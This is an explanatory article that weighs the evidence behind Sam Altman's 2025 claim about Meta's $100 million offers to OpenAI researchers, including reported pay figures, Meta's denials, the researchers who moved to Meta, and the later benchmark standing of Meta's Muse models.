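# Sam Altman's 2025 claim that Meta offered OpenAI researchers $100 million

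## What Altman said, and why Meta was hiring

On 17 June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that Meta had been trying to hire away OpenAI's staff with signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and was then assembling a team to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Both companies are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. A clip of his remark spread within hours, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, soon told Meta's employees that Altman was being dishonest.

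Altman made the remark about 22 minutes into the thirteenth episode of *Uncapped*, his brother Jack's podcast. The technology writer Siegler, in *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, went back to the recording because so many publications were repeating the number as fact. In Siegler's transcript, Altman says Meta had been making "giant offers to a lot of people on our team" and goes on: "like $100M signing bonuses, more than that comp [compensation] per year". *Altman Slams Meta Over ‘Crazy’ $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers* (Abdullahi, 2025) also quotes what came next, when Altman called the offers crazy and said he was pleased that "none of our best people" had yet accepted one.

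The press soon changed Altman's wording. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) had bonuses "as high as $100 million", and BroBible's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Reveals Meta Has Offered $100 Million Signing Bonuses* had "up to $100 million". A single $100 million offer would make "up to" true, but Altman gave the number as an example of what many people were getting. Altman's "like" is imprecise, though, and Siegler thinks it could mean "around" or just be a verbal tic.

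Altman made four claims in the passage, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. The $100 million was a signing bonus, which is money paid to a new employee for joining, at or soon after the start.
2. Yearly pay came to more than $100 million on top of that.
3. "A lot of people" at OpenAI got such offers.
4. None of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted.

The claim about yearly pay is the most extravagant, though the bonus got the headlines. Taken literally, a $100 million bonus plus more than $100 million a year comes to over half a billion dollars in four years. Siegler suspects Altman meant that an offer passed $100 million once the yearly pay was added to the bonus, which would be about a fifth as much. Altman never said who the "best people" were, which makes his claim about them hard to refute. It already looked doubtful by the end of the month, when Bloomberg reported that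 Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers, according to *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* (Sternlicht, 2025).

### How the pay works

A researcher at a frontier lab typically gets a salary, stock, and sometimes a signing bonus. For the highest-paid researchers, most of the pay is in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that salaries for many OpenAI roles start at over $200,000, with equity on top. Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Trying to Poach OpenAI Employees With ‘Giant’ $100 Million Offers* cites an average of $1.13 million a year for an OpenAI employee, from the pay-data site Levels.fyi. At that average, $100 million is nearly ninety years' pay. The salary and average-pay figures come from different years, and the first is a minimum, so the comparison is rough, but stock presumably accounts for much of the gap.

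Stock comes with a vesting schedule, which means the employee comes to own the promised shares in instalments, often over four years. An employee who leaves early gives up any shares that haven't vested. A "pay package" usually means the total value of an offer over its full term, so a $100 million package need not include a huge payment on the first day.

Siegler doubted the literal version of Altman's claim mainly because a company that pays everything up front gives people little reason to stay. Someone with a $100 million signing bonus could quit after a month and keep all of it, unless the contract let the employer claw it back. Suppose instead that the offer was a $10 million signing bonus and $90 million of stock that vests evenly over four years. A newspaper could still fairly call it a $100 million offer, but someone who quit after a year would leave with $32.5 million, ignoring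 salary and any change in the share price. Siegler expected Meta to offer a healthy sum at the start, to make up for the equity people would leave behind, and to tie most of the rest to time served or performance. That is an argument about what would be sensible, though, and Meta was not obviously being cautious in the summer of 2025.

Meta's stock was also easier to turn into cash. Meta is a public company, so its employees can sell vested shares on the stock market except during set periods around financial results. OpenAI was private in mid-2025, so its employees had to wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which they could sell some of their shares. Siegler notes that OpenAI seemed to hold these quite often, but the company decided when. A researcher comparing two offers of the same nominal value therefore had a reason to prefer Meta's, unless they expected OpenAI's shares to rise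 in value much faster.

### Altman's case against the offers

Altman thought enough of them did expect this. On the podcast he said that his staff had looked at the two paths and concluded that OpenAI had "a much better shot at actually delivering" superintelligence and might eventually be the more valuable company. An employee who holds OpenAI shares and expects the company to overtake Meta in value can turn down Meta's offer for financial reasons that have little to do with the mission.

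Altman objected to making "a ton of upfront, guaranteed comp" the reason to take a job, ahead of the work and the mission. He worried about who such offers would attract and what those people would care about once they arrived, and said, "I don't think that's going to set up a great culture." He also had a broader complaint about Meta, which Laptop Mag's *Why OpenAI engineers are turning down $100 million from Meta* covers at more length. He said he respected many things about the company, but "I don't think they're great at innovation". He thought Meta was trying to copy OpenAI, and that copying "basically never works" because the imitator is always heading to where its competitor used to be and never learns how to find anything new. Altman recalled Zuckerberg once saying that it was rational for Google to try social networking in Facebook's early days, but that people at Facebook could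 see it wouldn't work. Altman felt much the same about Meta's efforts in AI.

Altman had a strong incentive to say this, since Meta was trying to recruit his employees and some of them were surely listening. BroBible's editor, Cass Anderson, wasn't persuaded, arguing that the work is much the same at either company.

But people with less at stake had made a similar case before the podcast came out. For *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*, Goldman (2025) spoke to Erik Meijer, who had left a senior engineering post at Meta the year before. Meijer thought that huge salaries "will not stick if the company feels unstable", or if other researchers see a job there as a black mark. Deedy Das, a venture capitalist at Menlo Ventures, told Goldman that several researchers had turned Zuckerberg down for jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Das didn't attribute this to principle. "I'd say a lot more people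 are mercenary than they let on," he said, while some "have too much money already". If Das is right, the refusals that pleased Altman are weak evidence about culture, since rich people can afford to say no for many reasons.

### A bad spring for Llama

Meta was behind its rivals in AI when it was recruiting. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, the latest of its language models that others can use and modify for free. One version, Maverick, did well on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers, but the version tested there was not the one Meta had released. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

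Accounts differ on how bad this was. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the rules did not specifically forbid customized entries and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". The ordinary version did much worse, ranking below OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, and one user found it in 32nd place.

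Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's summary of the interview. He said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun gave the interview as he was leaving Meta to start his own company, and he had long been sceptical of large language models, so he is not a neutral witness. But LMArena's statement supports the central point, that Meta tested one model and released another.

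Meta had also delayed Behemoth, a bigger Llama 4 model that it had previewed in April as its most powerful yet. Campus Technology's *Meta Forms 'Superintelligence Group' to Pursue Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the delay to concerns that the model improved too little on earlier ones. Many of the people who might have fixed these problems were gone. Goldman reports that most of the researchers behind the original Llama had left Meta, that the head of its long-standing research lab had announced her departure in April, and that the company had laid off about 3,600 people earlier in the year. One researcher told Goldman that people no longer trusted Meta after those layoffs.

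### The call, the memo and Scale AI

Zuckerberg decided to start again with different people. In *Muse Wonder*, the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026) called this "a complete talent reboot". Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, described on the show how it began, and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the story. Shortly after the Llama 4 release, Zuckerberg started asking people for advice. Wang got a WhatsApp message asking if he had time for a call, which Zuckerberg remembers lasting about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

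The memo's first principle was talent density, the idea that a lab doesn't need many people if they are very good on average. Its second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said that the company disliked where Llama 4 was heading and that he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs. The two men were speaking a year and a half later, with a new model to promote, so their account may be neater than what happened. Still, the memo's reasoning fits what Meta did next. If a few dozen people decide whether a lab succeeds, a company with Meta's income can pay each of them an enormous amount and still spend less than it does on data centres.

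Meta recruited Wang first, through a deal with his company, Scale AI. On 12 June 2025, five days before the podcast, Meta announced that it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake, which valued the company at over $29 billion. Scale supplies the human labour that goes into training AI. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) describes how Scale began by hiring workers to draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs for makers of self-driving cars, and later moved into preparing data for language models and testing them. Wang founded Scale with Lucy Guo in 2016, as a 19-year-old student, with backing from the startup incubator Y Combinator, which Sam Altman then headed.

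Meta's stake in Scale AI carried no votes, and only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees would move to Meta, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). CNBC's explanation was that Meta wanted to avoid the regulatory risk of a full takeover, according to The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025). Microsoft, Google and Amazon had already made similar deals with Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, respectively, hiring the startups' leaders without buying the companies. Wang later said the deal took only five or six weeks from the first call, in an interview that appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026).

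The $14.3 billion was an investment in Scale, not pay for Wang. Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), said that Scale would distribute proceeds from the investment, and Axios reported that employees and investors would share in them. Meta also got closer access to a supplier of training data. But Siegler guesses that Wang personally received at least ten times the $100 million Altman cited, and Meta seems unlikely to have paid this much for 49% of Scale without him.

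### Zuckerberg as recruiter

Zuckerberg did much of the remaining hiring in person. He wanted about 50 people and was meeting researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Zuckerberg forms elite AI team to catch up with competitors*. He had desks at headquarters rearranged so that the new team would sit near him. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly forming an 'AI Superintelligence' team*, he kept a personal list of targets and discussed them with other executives in a WhatsApp group called "Recruiting Party". Part of his pitch was that Meta's advertising revenue could pay for vast data centres without outside investors, which would give researchers more computing power.

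Industry insiders told Fortune that fewer than 1,000 people in the world were qualified to build the most advanced language models. Goldman describes many of the best as comfortable where they were, on high six-figure or low seven-figure salaries. Altman explained the high pay offers in an August 2025 CNBC interview, reported by Fortune (2025). He said companies were betting that only "a handful of algorithmic ideas" stood between them and superintelligence, and that a "medium-sized handful of people" could find them.

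Other figures were circulating before Altman gave his. Das told Goldman that Zuckerberg was phoning candidates with offers starting at $2 million a year. One researcher considered that "not outrageous at all" and thought it would come mostly as equity. Das then wrote on LinkedIn that Zuckerberg was negotiating more than $10 million a year in "cold hard liquid money" for people at the big labs. Less than a week later, Altman gave a figure for yearly pay that was ten times as high.

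## Meta's denial and the evidence about the offers

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, responded to Altman on CNBC on 20 June, three days after the podcast. He said that OpenAI was making counteroffers to employees whom Meta had tried to hire. He was complaining that Altman had left this out, which hardly suggests that Meta's offers were small.

Bosworth was blunter on 26 June, at a company-wide meeting that someone leaked to The Verge. In remarks that Siegler quotes, he said "Sam is just being dishonest here" and accused Altman of "suggesting that we're doing this for every single person". Altman had said only "a lot of people on our team". Bosworth also complained that Altman had not mentioned the actual terms: "It's not [a] sign-on bonus. It's all these different things." According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,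 he told staff that Meta had "a small number of leadership roles" to fill and that the people who fill them "do command a premium".

Bosworth denied that Meta was making such offers to everyone and that the money was a signing bonus. He did not deny that a few people had offers worth $100 million in total, but it is less clear whether he confirmed it. Siegler points out that Bosworth never endorses the figure in the leaked quotes. The DeepLearning.AI article, citing WIRED, says he told employees that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million as total compensation, but that may just be a paraphrase of his words "all these different things".

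Lucas Beyer issued a denial on the same day. He was leaving OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, and several reports had suggested that the three got a $100 million sign-on bonus, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Bort and Temkin (2025), in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, quote his post on X: "no, we did not get 100M sign-on, that's fake news". This is better evidence than most because Beyer knew his own terms, but it covers only three people and one kind of payment. Gerut, in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta*, took him to be denying "that level of compensation" altogether, but Beyer denied only the sign-on bonus. He also couldn't speak for people who had turned Meta down, and Altman had said that none of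 his best people had accepted. Siegler thought that such public statements from recruits felt "a bit coordinated".

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, made the broadest denial. After WIRED reported in early July that some packages reached $300 million over four years, he called such statements false and said that people had "misrepresented" Meta's pay packages "all over the place". Meta did not offer Axios a correction and told it that it would not comment on recruits' pay.

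Zuckerberg responded similarly in a July interview with The Information. Siegler, in *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*, quotes him as saying that the reported details "aren't accurate by themselves", and then that it made sense to "do whatever it takes" to get the "50 or 70 or whatever it is" top researchers. Siegler calls this a "non-denial denial", which seems fair, because Zuckerberg didn't say whether the reported numbers were too high, too low or attached to the wrong people.

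### Where the figures come from

Journalists got most of their figures from unnamed sources. Siegler compared the June reports, and The Decoder (2025) summarised WIRED's reporting a few days later.

| Original report (2025) | What it described | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times (Metz and Isaac), 10 June | Packages of seven to nine figures, for dozens of researchers at OpenAI, Google and other labs | Unnamed people |
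| Wall Street Journal (Bobrowsky, Jin and Cohen), 22 June | $100 million packages for "some people" | Stated as fact |
| New York Times (Metz and Isaac), 27 June | More than 45 OpenAI researchers approached, some with formal offers, at least one as high as $100 million | Two unnamed people |
| The Information (Woo), 27 June | Eight-figure cash signing bonuses, plus eight figures in stock each year | Apparently an unnamed researcher whose friends had the offers |
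| WIRED (Schiffer), early July | Up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first; at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff | Several unnamed people with direct knowledge |

The report of 10 June is the best evidence that Altman didn't make the number up. It came out a week before the podcast, and Fortune (2025) repeated the seven-to-nine-figure range the same day, so neither outlet could have got it from him. (The Times' unnamed sources may have included people at OpenAI, of course, who had their own reasons to talk.)

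Some later reports seem to just repeat Altman's claim. In another Times article from late June, Metz stated as fact that Meta was offering signing bonuses that "top $100 million", but later in the article the figure was for "compensation packages" worth as much as $100 million. Siegler suspects that the first version came from Altman, in which case it adds nothing to what he said on the podcast.

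### Signing bonus or package

Except in that one sentence by Metz, these reports use the $100 million figure for an offer or a package. Only Woo's report gives a size for the signing bonus itself, which it puts at eight figures, or between $10 million and just under $100 million. With eight figures in stock each year as well, a four-year offer could be worth from $50 million to almost $500 million. Woo noted that cash payments this large are rare at big technology companies.

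9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple's head of foundation models more than $200M* quotes a similar account of the offers from Bloomberg. Recruits to Meta's superintelligence lab got a salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares as the largest part. The bonus could be higher for someone giving up a lot of startup equity. This probably mattered for OpenAI's staff. *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* (Field, 2025) cites a source who said the price of a unit of OpenAI equity had risen from $67 in May 2023 to $210 at the end of 2024, so people who joined before the rise had a lot to lose by leaving. Very large signing bonuses were therefore likely in some cases, even if none reached $100 million.

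According to The Decoder's summary, WIRED reported that the biggest packages included stock that vested immediately. This makes Bosworth's distinction less important than it sounds, because such stock works much like a signing bonus, except that its value can fall before the recruit sells it.

Here is an invented example. Suppose Meta offers a researcher a four-year package with these parts:

- a $20 million signing bonus in cash
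- $80 million of stock that vests on the first day
- $96 million of stock that vests evenly over the second, third and fourth years
- a salary of $1 million a year

Newspapers could truthfully report the same offer as $200 million in total, $101 million in the first year, or a $20 million signing bonus. Bosworth could truthfully say that it was not a $100 million signing bonus. But the researcher would own $100 million in cash and shares on the first day, and a friend who heard about it could easily describe it to others as a $100 million signing bonus.

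Coverage of Ruoming Pang's pay also mixed annual and multi-year figures. Pang ran Apple's team for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI products run on. Bloomberg described his offer from Meta as worth "tens of millions of dollars per year" and also as more than $200 million over several years, which can both be true. 9to5Mac then wrote that the package reportedly exceeded the pay of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. Cook made $74.6 million in a single year, according to *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million* (Shibu, 2025). If Pang's $200 million covered four years, he would get about $50 million a year, which is less than Cook made.

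Shibu adds that most of Pang's package depended on how long he stayed and on Meta's stock hitting certain targets. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, again citing Bloomberg, says the stock grants typically depend on performance and may take longer than the usual four years to vest. This is hard to reconcile with WIRED's report of immediate vesting, unless the two outlets were describing different offers or different parts of the same ones. Perhaps the first year's stock vested immediately and the rest had conditions.

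The best support for Altman's literal wording comes from Alex Heath, the Verge journalist who reported Bosworth's denial. In *Why AI researchers are getting paid like NBA All-Stars*, a Verge podcast from the end of July, Heath (2025) said he had heard that researchers at competing labs were tempted by "getting $100 million up front to just join a company". He added that they would have to repay it if they left early, and that many of the stock awards depended on performance. Heath was speaking loosely and named no source, so he may have been repeating a figure already well known in the industry. If he was right, though, the repayment condition addressed Siegler's reason for doubting the literal version, which was that someone could take the money and leave.

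Altman was probably wrong, strictly speaking, about the form of the money. Most of the evidence is for packages of $100 million or more that included a smaller cash bonus. But Bosworth's correction would be misleading if it left his audience thinking that recruits had to wait years for most of the money, since those with the largest offers may not have had to.

### The yearly figure

The reports give less support to Altman's claim that Meta was offering more than $100 million a year on top of the bonus. The largest packages WIRED reported passed $100 million in the first year but came to at most $300 million over four years, so the other three years would average less than $67 million each. Taken literally, Altman's words imply more than $500 million over four years, and none of these reports describes Meta offering an OpenAI employee anything close to that.

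Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had a similarly structured package. The New York Times reported that Meta was paying him $250 million over four years, with potentially up to $100 million of it in the first year. Deitke didn't come from OpenAI, so his pay isn't direct evidence of the offers Altman had in mind, but it makes WIRED's account of them more believable.

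Only one reported offer would clearly have averaged more than $100 million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, or up to $250 million a year. Stone told Axios that this was "inaccurate and ridiculous", and Tulloch didn't take the offer at the time. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025), citing WIRED, reports that members of the startup turned down offers of $200 million to more than $1 billion. Even if the Journal's number was right, it was the top of a range, and the offer was to someone who presumably owned a good part of a new company. It is weak evidence for Altman's claim in June, which was about OpenAI's own employees.

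Bosworth's own pay is public. Siegler puts it at just under $24 million a year, almost all of it in stock that vests over four years. Four years of that comes to nearly $96 million, so Bosworth himself had a package of roughly $100 million, counted the same way, when he played down the idea of $100 million offers. Bort and Temkin made a similar point about Meta's other senior officers, most of whom had earned between $20 million and $24 million a year.

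The comparison also shows why the time period matters. A package of $100 million over four years would pay a researcher about as much a year as one of Meta's top executives. That is extraordinary for a researcher, but Meta has paid that much before. More than $100 million in one year would be new for the company. Its chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, was the best paid of its top executives in 2024, with $25.5 million, and Gerut found that none of the others had made $100 million in any of the past three years.

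Filings won't show what the researchers got, because US securities rules make public companies disclose the pay of a few top executive officers but not of other employees, however much they earn. No offer letter or sworn testimony seems to have come to light since then either. The terms of the offers may be one reason. OpenAI's global affairs team wrote in a blog post, which Field quotes, that some came with deadlines of just a few hours or with restrictions on "whether or how they can be discussed".

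### How many people

The two Times articles from late June differ on how many people at OpenAI had offers. In the first, one unnamed person told Metz that Meta had made more than 45 offers to OpenAI researchers. In the second, two unnamed people told Metz and Isaac that Meta had reached out to more than 45 of them, that some had received formal offers, and that at least one offer was as high as $100 million. The second account is more careful and has more sources. It is also much less dramatic, because only some of the researchers Meta contacted had formal offers.

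WIRED's count of at least ten very large offers is the highest specific number reported for OpenAI. The Decoder adds that these were mainly for leadership roles, which matches what Bosworth said about the big offers at the meeting. Altman and Bosworth could have been describing the same ten people. Offers in the hundreds of millions of dollars to ten of his senior researchers may well have seemed like "a lot" to Altman, while Bosworth could have seen a small number of leaders in a company with tens of thousands of employees.

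OpenAI's own blog post is awkward for Altman because it described the "eye-popping offers" as going to only "a handful of terrifically talented researchers" at OpenAI and other companies. OpenAI published the post within a few weeks of the podcast, and it had good reason to stress how aggressive Meta was being. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later said on a podcast that Meta had gone after half of his direct reports, according to Fortune (2025). That sounds like more people, but an executive has a limited number of direct reports, and being pursued is not the same as having an offer.

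Meta offered much less to most of the people it wanted to hire for AI work. Field reports that it was offering between $1 million and $1.4 million a year for many AI roles, counting salary, bonus and stock. One engineer who didn't pursue such a job suspected that even this pay depended on subjective performance targets. On the podcast with Heath, Field said that only the very top researchers were getting the "crazy offers". Altman may have meant that Meta had made large offers to many people and that the largest were around $100 million, which fits the reporting fairly well. If he meant that Meta had offered $100 million to many people, the evidence supports this for perhaps ten people, and it comes from anonymous sources.

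### Guesses about motive

People suspected both sides of choosing their words for effect, but nobody has shown what either intended. One commenter on X suggested that Altman had cited the $100 million figure to make candidates think they "were being lowballed". A researcher pleased with a $20 million offer might have felt differently after hearing that others were getting $100 million. Beyer, who had just been through the recruiting process, replied: "Yes, it was a brilliant move, gotta give him that". The Decoder also wondered whether Altman was trying to disrupt Meta's recruiting by pushing up the price, but allowed that he might really have heard the number from his staff.

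Bosworth told employees that Altman was known to exaggerate and was doing it now because Meta was "succeeding at getting talent from OpenAI". Siegler allows for more innocent explanations, including that Altman misspoke, or that someone told him the value of a whole offer and he mistook it for the bonus. That would be an easy mistake because the packages were so complicated.

Siegler also thinks the number could do damage inside Meta, where an engineer earning $250,000 would learn that a newcomer was getting $100 million. The median Meta employee made $417,400 in 2024, according to Gerut, and would need about 240 years to earn that much. Siegler reads Bosworth's answer mainly as an attempt to calm these employees. This reading fits the setting, since Bosworth was answering a question at a staff meeting and didn't know his reply would reach the press. A longtime Meta engineer might well have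 been relieved to hear that the market was "not that hot" and that the money was for a few leaders.

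## Who went to Meta, who refused, and who later left

Altman's fourth claim was that none of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted an offer from Meta. This may have been true on 17 June, when the podcast came out. By 28 June, news outlets had reported that eight OpenAI researchers were leaving for Meta.

The first three to go to Meta were Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai, who had opened OpenAI's Zurich office only about half a year earlier. Before that, they worked at Google, where they helped write the 2020 paper that introduced the Vision Transformer. It applied the design behind language models to images, and other researchers soon adopted it widely. Next came Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's o-series of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Meta badly needed his experience because it had not yet released a reasoning model.

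Meta then signed Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren on Friday 27 June. Yu had led OpenAI's perception team, according to the Bloomberg report that Fortune carried.

### The memo of 30 June

The following Monday, Zuckerberg told staff that all of Meta's AI work would now be done in one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang would lead it as chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, an investor who used to run the software platform GitHub, would lead work on products and applied research. In the memo, which Fortune published in full, Zuckerberg also named eleven new hires and described what each had done.

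| New hire | Came from | Work that Zuckerberg credited |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Training methods for reasoning models; the o-series |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode, o4-mini; led multimodal post-training |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o's image generation; earlier image models at Google |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3, o4-mini; led a post-training group |
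| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini; led the perception team |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4.1, o3; led synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Technical lead for Gemini's pre-training; reasoning for Gemini 2.5 |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference, meaning the running of trained models |
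| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, a voice AI startup | Technical lead for Maya, its voice assistant |

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant. Synthetic data is training material that comes from AI models rather than people.

Seven of the eleven people listed in the memo came from OpenAI. The memo left out the three from Zurich, whom Siegler adds in *Zuck's Eleven* to reach ten. He wouldn't judge whether these were OpenAI's best people, "but it's a lot, no question".

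Zuckerberg wrote these descriptions to impress his own staff, and he used the word "co-creator" generously. He credited five of the seven with work on o3 or on the o-series as a whole. That could mean Meta had raided one of OpenAI's most important projects, or that many people work on every big model. *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) reports that OpenAI listed more than 20 "foundational researchers" for o1, its first reasoning model. So a credit on a famous model doesn't show that someone was among its most important contributors.

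The jobs they held at OpenAI are better evidence. Yu, Bi, Ren and Zhao had each led a team or group there, and companies don't usually give those jobs to people they consider second-rate. Zhao has the strongest claim to being one of the "best people". He co-authored the original ChatGPT research paper and was one of the foundational researchers on o1. In late July, Zuckerberg made him chief scientist of the new lab. Wagner reports that by then, more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit in two months.

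The people who directed OpenAI's research, including Mark Chen, stayed that summer. Altman was right if he meant only them, but if he meant a wider group of perhaps 50 or 100 top researchers, his claim was out of date within about ten days.

### "Quite far down their list"

Altman replied to the memo the same day, in a Slack message to OpenAI's staff that WIRED obtained. He conceded that Meta had hired some "great people" but wrote that it had missed its "top people and had to go quite far down their list", according to *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive* (Nolan, 2025). He also wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and called Meta's behaviour "somewhat distasteful". He told staff that OpenAI's stock had much more upside than Meta's, which had closed at a record high that day, and hinted that OpenAI was reviewing researchers' pay.

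On the podcast, Altman had said that none of OpenAI's best people were going. Now he was saying that the people who went weren't Meta's first choices, which is a different claim, because someone could be tenth on Meta's list and still be one of the best researchers at OpenAI.

There is decent evidence for the new version in the case of the chief scientist job. Altman said he had lost track of how many OpenAI people Meta had tried to recruit for it, and WIRED reported that one senior OpenAI researcher had turned it down. Meta had been looking for months before it announced Zhao's appointment. Zuckerberg said Zhao had been "our lead scientist from day one" and that the title only made this formal. Both accounts can be true, since Zhao could have led the lab's science from its first day without being the first person Meta asked.

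Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, rebuffed Meta's attempt to buy Safe Superintelligence, the startup he founded after leaving OpenAI. Meta then hired the startup's chief executive, Daniel Gross, in early July. Staff at Thinking Machines Lab, another startup founded by former OpenAI employees, at first turned down Meta's offers, including some of the largest reported.

Some of those who refused said that money wasn't the point. Field's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* cites people in the industry who said that researchers with good salaries and secure jobs would rather work somewhere that shares their values. For some this meant safety, and for others building AI as fast as possible. This is plausible, though Das's remark that people are more mercenary than they let on applies here too.

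Altman was also in a poor position to know how far down its list Meta had gone, since he presumably hadn't seen the list. He would have heard about offers mainly from his own employees, and those who had turned Meta down had more reason to tell him than those still deciding. OpenAI's managers also didn't treat the losses as minor, since Chen compared them to a burglary in his own memo.

Refusals also didn't always last. Andrew Tulloch, the Thinking Machines co-founder who had rejected an offer that the Wall Street Journal put at up to $1.5 billion, joined Meta a few months later. Nobody has reported what he got, according to a summary of the Journal's later reporting in 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). He had worked at Meta for eleven years before leaving for OpenAI in 2023, so it is hard to say whether the second offer was better or he changed his mind about going back.

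### A messy first autumn

In August 2025 Meta paused most hiring for the new division. According to the memo, which Field saw, the company was planning its 2026 budget after a year of rapid growth and would still make "business critical" hires. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesperson, called the news "mundane". Wang also split the division into four teams. The most important team for the expensive recruits was TBD Lab, a small group that would train the largest models.

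Press reports exaggerated how many of the recruits had already left. Meta told Field that only one active member of TBD Lab, Ethan Knight, had left, after less than a month. Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, whom the press had also counted as departures, had never started work in the lab. Several people left other parts of the division, including Chaya Nayak, a product director who went to OpenAI.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, which had several thousand employees, but spared TBD Lab. The cuts fell on the older teams and probably hurt morale, which Goldman's sources had already described as poor. They are little evidence of how good the new researchers were, and they were consistent with the emphasis on talent density in Wang's original memo.

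### The Muse models

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, which made Meta competitive again a year after the Llama 4 embarrassment. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines results from several AI benchmarks into one score. Muse Spark scored 52, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). That put it between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6.

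Muse Spark kept improving. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that version 1.3, the fourth in five months, ranked behind two Claude models on 2 September. The variant with that score was in a limited preview for Meta's partners.

Muse Wonder followed on 12 October in two versions, and the stronger one, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 (Chen 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). In quarterly results published nine days later, Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" (Meta 2026). In his June 2025 memo, he had aimed to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", so by his own standard Meta was only a few months late.

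Meta does worse in the newest results. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its index and based 60% of the score on private questions or answers, which should make it harder for a lab to train a model for the test. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 to 57 when the tests changed, so scores from before and after are not comparable, but the order of the models is still informative.

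The score of 44 is for the ordinary Muse Wonder, which outside developers can build on. Muse Wonder Full comes only with a subscription to Muse Code, Meta's coding tool. If Artificial Analysis included the Full version in the October ranking, it scored no higher than Gemini's 50. As with Llama 4, Meta's most impressive results came from versions that most developers couldn't use in their own products, although this time the restriction was public from the start.

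Meta does better among cheap models. Muse Ember, which it released in November, matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task.

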